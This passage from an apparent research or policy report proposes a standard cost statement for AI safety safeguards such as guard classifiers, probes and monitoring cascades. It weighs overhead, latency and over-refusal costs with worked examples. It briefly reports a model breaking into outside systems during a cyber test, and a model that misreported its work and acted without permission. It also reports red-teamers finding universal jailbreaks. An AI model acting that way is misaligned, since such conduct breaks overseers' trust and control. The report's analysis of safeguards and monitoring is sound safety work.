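If a guard checks only prompts, the false-alarm rate measured with a small model also holds for a larger one, because the guard classifies each prompt the same way regardless of which model it protects. The rate may change if the guard checks answers, since a larger model may write different ones.

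Frontier developers can get most of what they need to estimate compute from academic papers on guards, probes and repeated sampling, provided the papers report parameter and token counts as well as percentages. The same is true of papers on safety training for estimating training compute. But the main drawback of safety training may be lost capability, and small experiments can only suggest which abilities to test first for such losses.

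## What a cost statement must contain for a developer to decide

Better cost figures are useful only if developers act on them. Few companies publicly explain why they adopted or dropped a safety method, and their explanations support different conclusions.

### Whether cost affects adoption

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike claims that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download, which could explain much of its popularity.

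He adds that costs discourage adoption even without competitors. Customers pay less for a less capable model, and each day of delay is a day without sales. But a company would adopt a method that improves its product even if it cared nothing about safety. For example, in OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion and uses about 135 times as much compute per token.

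Anthropic's first set of classifiers is the clearest case of a safeguard held back by its overhead and refusals. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned it to reduce both.

OpenAI, by contrast, accepted an overhead almost as high in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed an incident in which an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, as well as early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI now monitors the model with a cascade that starts with probes on every token and ends with automated investigators. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

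OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI accepted this delay days after Anthropic, its closest rival, had insisted its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

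In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, shortly before its planned October launch, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed the company's progress but didn't end it. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

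These decisions contradict Leike less than they seem to. Monitoring a model during training doesn't make the finished product slower or less capable, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost directly to customers. A model that misleads users about its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

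Competition still affects OpenAI's policies. AINews quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 safety rules that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed common safety standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively and that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind.

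Cost probably influences how a company meets a safety requirement more than whether it has one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models above a certain level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A company with such a rule needs the least costly method that satisfies it, and published cost figures can help the company find that method. This conclusion is based on public statements from two companies, both of which want to appear careful.

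### A one-page cost statement

This report combines the four views on what papers should report into the form below, which no conference or company uses. The invented example entries describe a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checks every prompt and answer of a main model with 70 billion.

| Field | Example entry | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline system | 70B model with its usual safety training and no guard, on eight 80 GB GPUs of a named type | whether the comparison applies to the developer's own service |
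| Added training FLOPs | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ for the final run, 9.6 × 10¹⁹ for all 20 runs | whether to train a new version for each new model |
| Inference overhead | guard parameters ÷ main-model parameters × share of tokens checked = 11% | how much compute to set aside for serving |
| Added latency | 40 ms at the median and 210 ms at the 99th percentile, at 30 requests per second | whether the product stays within its time limit |
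| Throughput | at most 40 requests per second without the guard and 36 with it, for 300-token prompts and 700-token answers | how many more GPUs to buy |
| Memory | 16 GB for the guard's parameters, plus its cache | whether the method fits on the GPUs already in use |
| Capability deltas | −0.2 points on GSM8K (95% interval −1.4 to +1.0) | whether customers would notice a loss |
| Over-refusal on ordinary requests | 0.30% of 20,000 harmless requests (95% interval 0.23% to 0.38%) | how many users the method would turn away |
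| Engineering changes | answers must pass through the guard before release; no access to activations needed | whether the team can install the method, and how soon |
| Safety gain at the same settings | attack success falls from 40% to 5% on a named test | whether the protection justifies the costs above |

A developer with a different main model can put that model's parameter count into the overhead formula. The other entries can also be easy to misread unless authors define them carefully.

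#### The baseline

Readers can easily apply a percentage to the wrong baseline. eWeek describes OpenAI's 20% overhead as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring. But if the monitored inference uses 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 20, which is a sixth of the new total of 120. The share is smaller still if the cluster also does unmonitored work. If the monitored inference were half of the original workload, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

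OpenAI also says the overhead varies a lot between training and evaluation workloads. A research paper should therefore name the workload its percentage was measured on, and give a range if it tested more than one.

#### Delay for the slowest requests

A cost statement needs more than the median delay, as cascades show. Anthropic's cascade sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a guard, so more than nine in ten requests never wait for it. The median delay is therefore close to zero however slow the guard is, but the 99th percentile would reveal the slowness.

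The slowest 1% of requests matter more for AI agents, which may call a model many times to complete one task. If an agent makes 50 calls and each has an independent 1% chance of a long delay, about 40% of tasks will include at least one.

Delay also depends on how busy the service is. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and the length of each check varies randomly, the average time from arrival to verdict is:

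average time = 1 ÷ (checks the guard can do per second − requests per second)

A guard that can do 100 checks per second takes an average of 20 milliseconds to respond at 50 requests per second, but 200 milliseconds at 95. A paper that measured the guard on a nearly idle machine would report about 10 milliseconds. A cost statement must therefore include the load as well as the delay.

#### Memory and engineering work

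How much a guard's memory use matters depends on how much GPU memory the service has. The 70B model in the example takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. On eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, that leaves 500 gigabytes free, and the guard would use only 16 of them. On two such GPUs, only 20 gigabytes are free, and the guard would leave 4. The service needs that space to store intermediate results for requests in progress, so it could handle far fewer requests at once.

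A method that needs almost no compute can still take too much engineering work to adopt. A company that rents a closed model usually can't read its activations, so it can't install a probe. Even the model's owner may have to change its serving software. OpenAI describes "substantial engineering work" to isolate its research systems, and some of its workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to the new environments. A count of FLOPs includes none of this. Casper and colleagues also leave human labour out of their definition of development, so even a report that fully followed their principles would omit it. Authors could state which parts of the serving system they changed and roughly how many weeks this took.

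#### One setting for every row

A paper can make a safeguard with an adjustable threshold look good on every measure by reporting each measure at a different threshold. Suppose a guard refuses 0.1% of ordinary requests at a lenient setting and stops 95% of attacks at a strict one. A reader who sees only those two numbers will assume that one setting achieves both, but the strict setting might refuse 0.4% of ordinary requests. Google's cascade has the same problem, because its lowest error and its 50-fold saving came from different settings. Authors who report several settings should fill in a column for each.

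### A worked decision

In the next example, a company pays $100 million a month to serve one billion requests, or 10 cents each. It is choosing between two safeguards. The older one has a 23.7% inference overhead and refuses 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer one has a 1% overhead and refuses 0.05%. These percentages are Anthropic's published figures for two generations of its classifiers, but the example assumes the company measured both safeguards itself, in the same way. The other numbers are invented, including a $1 loss for each harmless request refused. For simplicity, the example also assumes that all one billion requests are harmless.

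| Monthly figure | Older safeguard | Newer safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Extra serving cost | $23.7 million | $1 million |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.8 million | 500,000 |
| Loss from those refusals | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Total cost | $27.5 million | $1.5 million |

A safeguard breaks even when the harm it prevents is worth as much as it costs:

h × v = o × B + r × N × c

- h is the number of harmful answers that the safeguard prevents in a month.
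- v is the value of preventing one of them.
- o is the inference overhead, and B is the monthly serving bill without the safeguard.
- r is the share of harmless requests refused, N is the number of such requests, and c is the loss from refusing one.

The right side is the total in the table. If the company expects to use the safeguard for a limited time, it should add the one-off costs of training and installation, divided by the number of months of expected use.

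The loss per refusal, c, is uncertain, but the company could study it by comparing how often users cancel their subscriptions with and without a recent refusal, although people who ask sensitive questions may differ from other users in other ways. The result matters more for the newer safeguard, whose refusals cost more than its compute if c is above $2, compared with about $6.24 for the older one.

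The left side is much harder to estimate. Suppose 100,000 requests a month are attempts to get help with weapons, and either safeguard lowers their success rate from 86% to 5%. Each would prevent 81,000 harmful answers a month. Dividing each safeguard's total cost by that number gives its break-even value of v, about $340 for the older safeguard and $19 for the newer one.

Suppose that one in every hundred million such answers leads to a disaster with $10 billion in damage. Preventing one answer is then worth $100 on average, so only the newer safeguard is worth its cost. If the rate is one in a million, preventing an answer is worth $10,000, and both safeguards are well worth their cost. Nobody has good enough data to choose between these two probabilities.

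A paper about a safeguard can report how often test attacks succeed, but it can't supply the value v, which depends on how many real users will attack a particular service and what they would do with the answers. It also depends on whose losses count. A company that considers only its own legal and commercial risk will use a lower figure than a government that counts damage to everyone.

### Comparing methods that protect equally well

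A developer doesn't need v to choose between two methods that prevent the same harm. The term h × v is the same for both, so the better method is the one with the lower total cost. In the example, the newer safeguard cuts serving costs by $22.7 million and refusals by 3.3 million a month, so it is the better choice whatever value the company gives to a refusal or a harmful answer.

Other comparisons need a value for c but still not for v. Suppose a third safeguard protects equally well, with a 5% overhead and a refusal rate of 0.01%. Each month, it costs $4 million more to run than the newer safeguard but refuses 400,000 fewer harmless requests. It is therefore the better choice if refusing a harmless request costs the company more than $10.

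The cost of installation can change the decision for a smaller service. If switching from the older safeguard to the newer one takes $10 million of engineering work, the company in the example recovers the money in about 12 days. A service with a thousandth of the traffic would save $26,000 a month and need 32 years to recover the same amount.

Authors can help developers compare methods by reporting costs at several levels of protection. Suppose guard A stops 90% of attacks while refusing 0.1% of ordinary requests, and guard B stops 95% while refusing 0.2%. Neither is clearly better. But if the authors also report that A refuses 0.4% when set to stop 95%, a developer who needs that level of protection can see that B refuses half as many ordinary requests.

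However, two methods that protect equally well on one test may not do so in practice. Anthropic's single exchange classifier and its two-stage cascade had almost the same number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers needed less time on average to find one in the cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks (attack strategies that work on most questions in a subject) for the cascade, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The safety row should therefore list who attacked the system, for how long and with what tools. If two methods stop different kinds of attack, the developer can't leave harm out of the comparison and has to decide which kind of attack matters more.

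The comparison also can't show whether a developer should install any safeguard at all. To decide that, the developer needs either an estimate of v or a rule that sets a minimum level of protection. OpenAI applied such a rule when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the model fell short of its safety standard. A company can apply such a standard without putting a price on each dishonest answer.

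### Objections to a standard

#### Small research groups

A university team can fill in several of the ten fields without new experiments. It already knows its baseline and the engineering changes it made, and it can calculate training FLOPs, inference overhead and the memory for a guard's parameters from model sizes and token counts.

The measurements can also be small. Timing 1,000 ten-second requests one at a time takes less than three hours, and the ten slowest give a rough 99th percentile. If a system refuses none of n harmless requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its refusal rate is about 3 ÷ n. A team that sees no refusals in 3,000 requests can therefore rule out a rate much above 0.1% for requests of that kind.

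Repeating the training to see how much the results vary takes more compute, but not always a prohibitive amount. The safety training in the first section used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Repeating it on GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would take about 29 GPU-hours, or less than $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning can require far more, so authors should be free to give an estimate or write "not measured". Writing "not measured" is more useful than a word such as "minimal" because it shows the developer what to test.

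#### Gaming

If low costs help a paper get published, authors have a reason to choose flattering test conditions. Without falsifying any numbers, they could pair an 8B guard with a 400B model and report a 2% overhead, time the guard on an idle machine, or use short prompts that suit their method.

Casper and colleagues warn that developers subject to loose rules will practise "creative compliance", and quote the economist Jón Danielsson's observation that statistical relationships break down once policy depends on them. They mainly recommend itemised reports, which an auditor could check. In safety papers, the overhead formula makes some of this checking possible, because readers can replace the 400B model with their own. A published configuration file and timing script would let another team check the rest.

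A standard can also create new loopholes. If it exempts free, openly available models, a company could release a nearly finished guard, then count only the last stage of its training. Casper's team suggests closing a similar gap in legal thresholds by counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. The team also wants authorities to review their standards perhaps every three or six months. That may be too often for academic conferences, which are mostly annual, but reviewing the test prompts and loads every year would make it harder for authors to tune methods to them.

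#### Commercial secrecy

Companies often publish relative costs and keep the absolute ones private. Cunningham's team says its final classifier is more than 40 times less costly than an exchange classifier, and OpenAI gives its monitoring overhead as a share of the inference it monitors. Neither gives the cost in dollars or FLOPs.

Even an overhead percentage can reveal the size of a company's main model. If a guard and a main model process the same tokens, the main model's size is roughly the guard's size divided by the overhead, so an 8B guard with a 2% overhead implies a main model with about 400 billion active parameters. A company that wants to keep this secret could publish the percentage without the guard's size, and publish a complete cost statement for the same method on an open model. Cunningham's team did part of this when it used Google's Gemma models to illustrate the arithmetic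 of its probes.

Ratios are enough for many decisions if at least one of them has a known baseline. A developer who learns only that a safeguard adds 40 times less overhead than its predecessor doesn't know whether the overhead fell from 40% to 1% or from 400% to 10%. The statement should therefore always include the overhead relative to the same model without the method, even if every other cost is relative to something else.

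#### Rejecting promising ideas too early

A cost statement could lead reviewers to reject a method that would later become practical, as Anthropic's classifiers did. The risk is greatest for small groups, which often lack the resources to optimise their software before publishing.

Authors can reduce this risk by reporting the factors that produce the overhead. Suppose a guard adds 30% because it is 30% of the size of the main model and checks all traffic. If a probe could safely limit the guard to a tenth of the traffic, the overhead would fall to about 3%. Readers can judge whether such a probe seems plausible.

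Reviewers also need to treat high costs as information for users of the method, not as a reason for rejection. A prototype with 100% overhead can still make a good paper if it stops attacks that no other method stops. Companies that might deploy it can set their own limits, which vary. OpenAI was willing to spend 20% more on monitoring a model it considered dangerous, while a company with a simple chatbot might not accept 2%.

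### What conferences and funders could require

A conference could ask anyone submitting a paper that proposes a safety method to include the statement as an appendix. The statement should have fields for numbers instead of checkboxes, because authors sometimes tick a box for information that their papers don't contain. Each field would accept a measurement, an estimate with an explanation of how it was made, or "not measured". The completed statements should be public, unlike CVPR's compute forms.

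Reviewers would only need to check that the costs and the safety gain come from the same settings, that the baseline is the system a developer would otherwise use, and that the paper's text doesn't contradict the form. A short program could recalculate the FLOPs and the overhead from the parameter and token counts. Conferences could start with the refusal rate on ordinary requests and the fields that need no new experiments, then add latency and throughput after agreeing on a standard load.

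Funders, unlike conferences, could require a cost statement for every method that a grant pays for, including those that failed and never led to a paper. This would help correct the published record, in which methods with falling costs are probably overrepresented. Funders could also require the result for each test question, so other researchers can calculate the margin of error for a capability loss.

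Funders may help most by paying for an independent laboratory that runs published methods on the same open models, hardware and traffic. Latency figures from different papers would then be comparable for the first time, and a small group could send its code instead of renting GPUs. The laboratory could also set each method to the same level of protection before measuring its compute, latency and capability loss. Researchers rarely have the time or incentive to do this for their competitors' methods.
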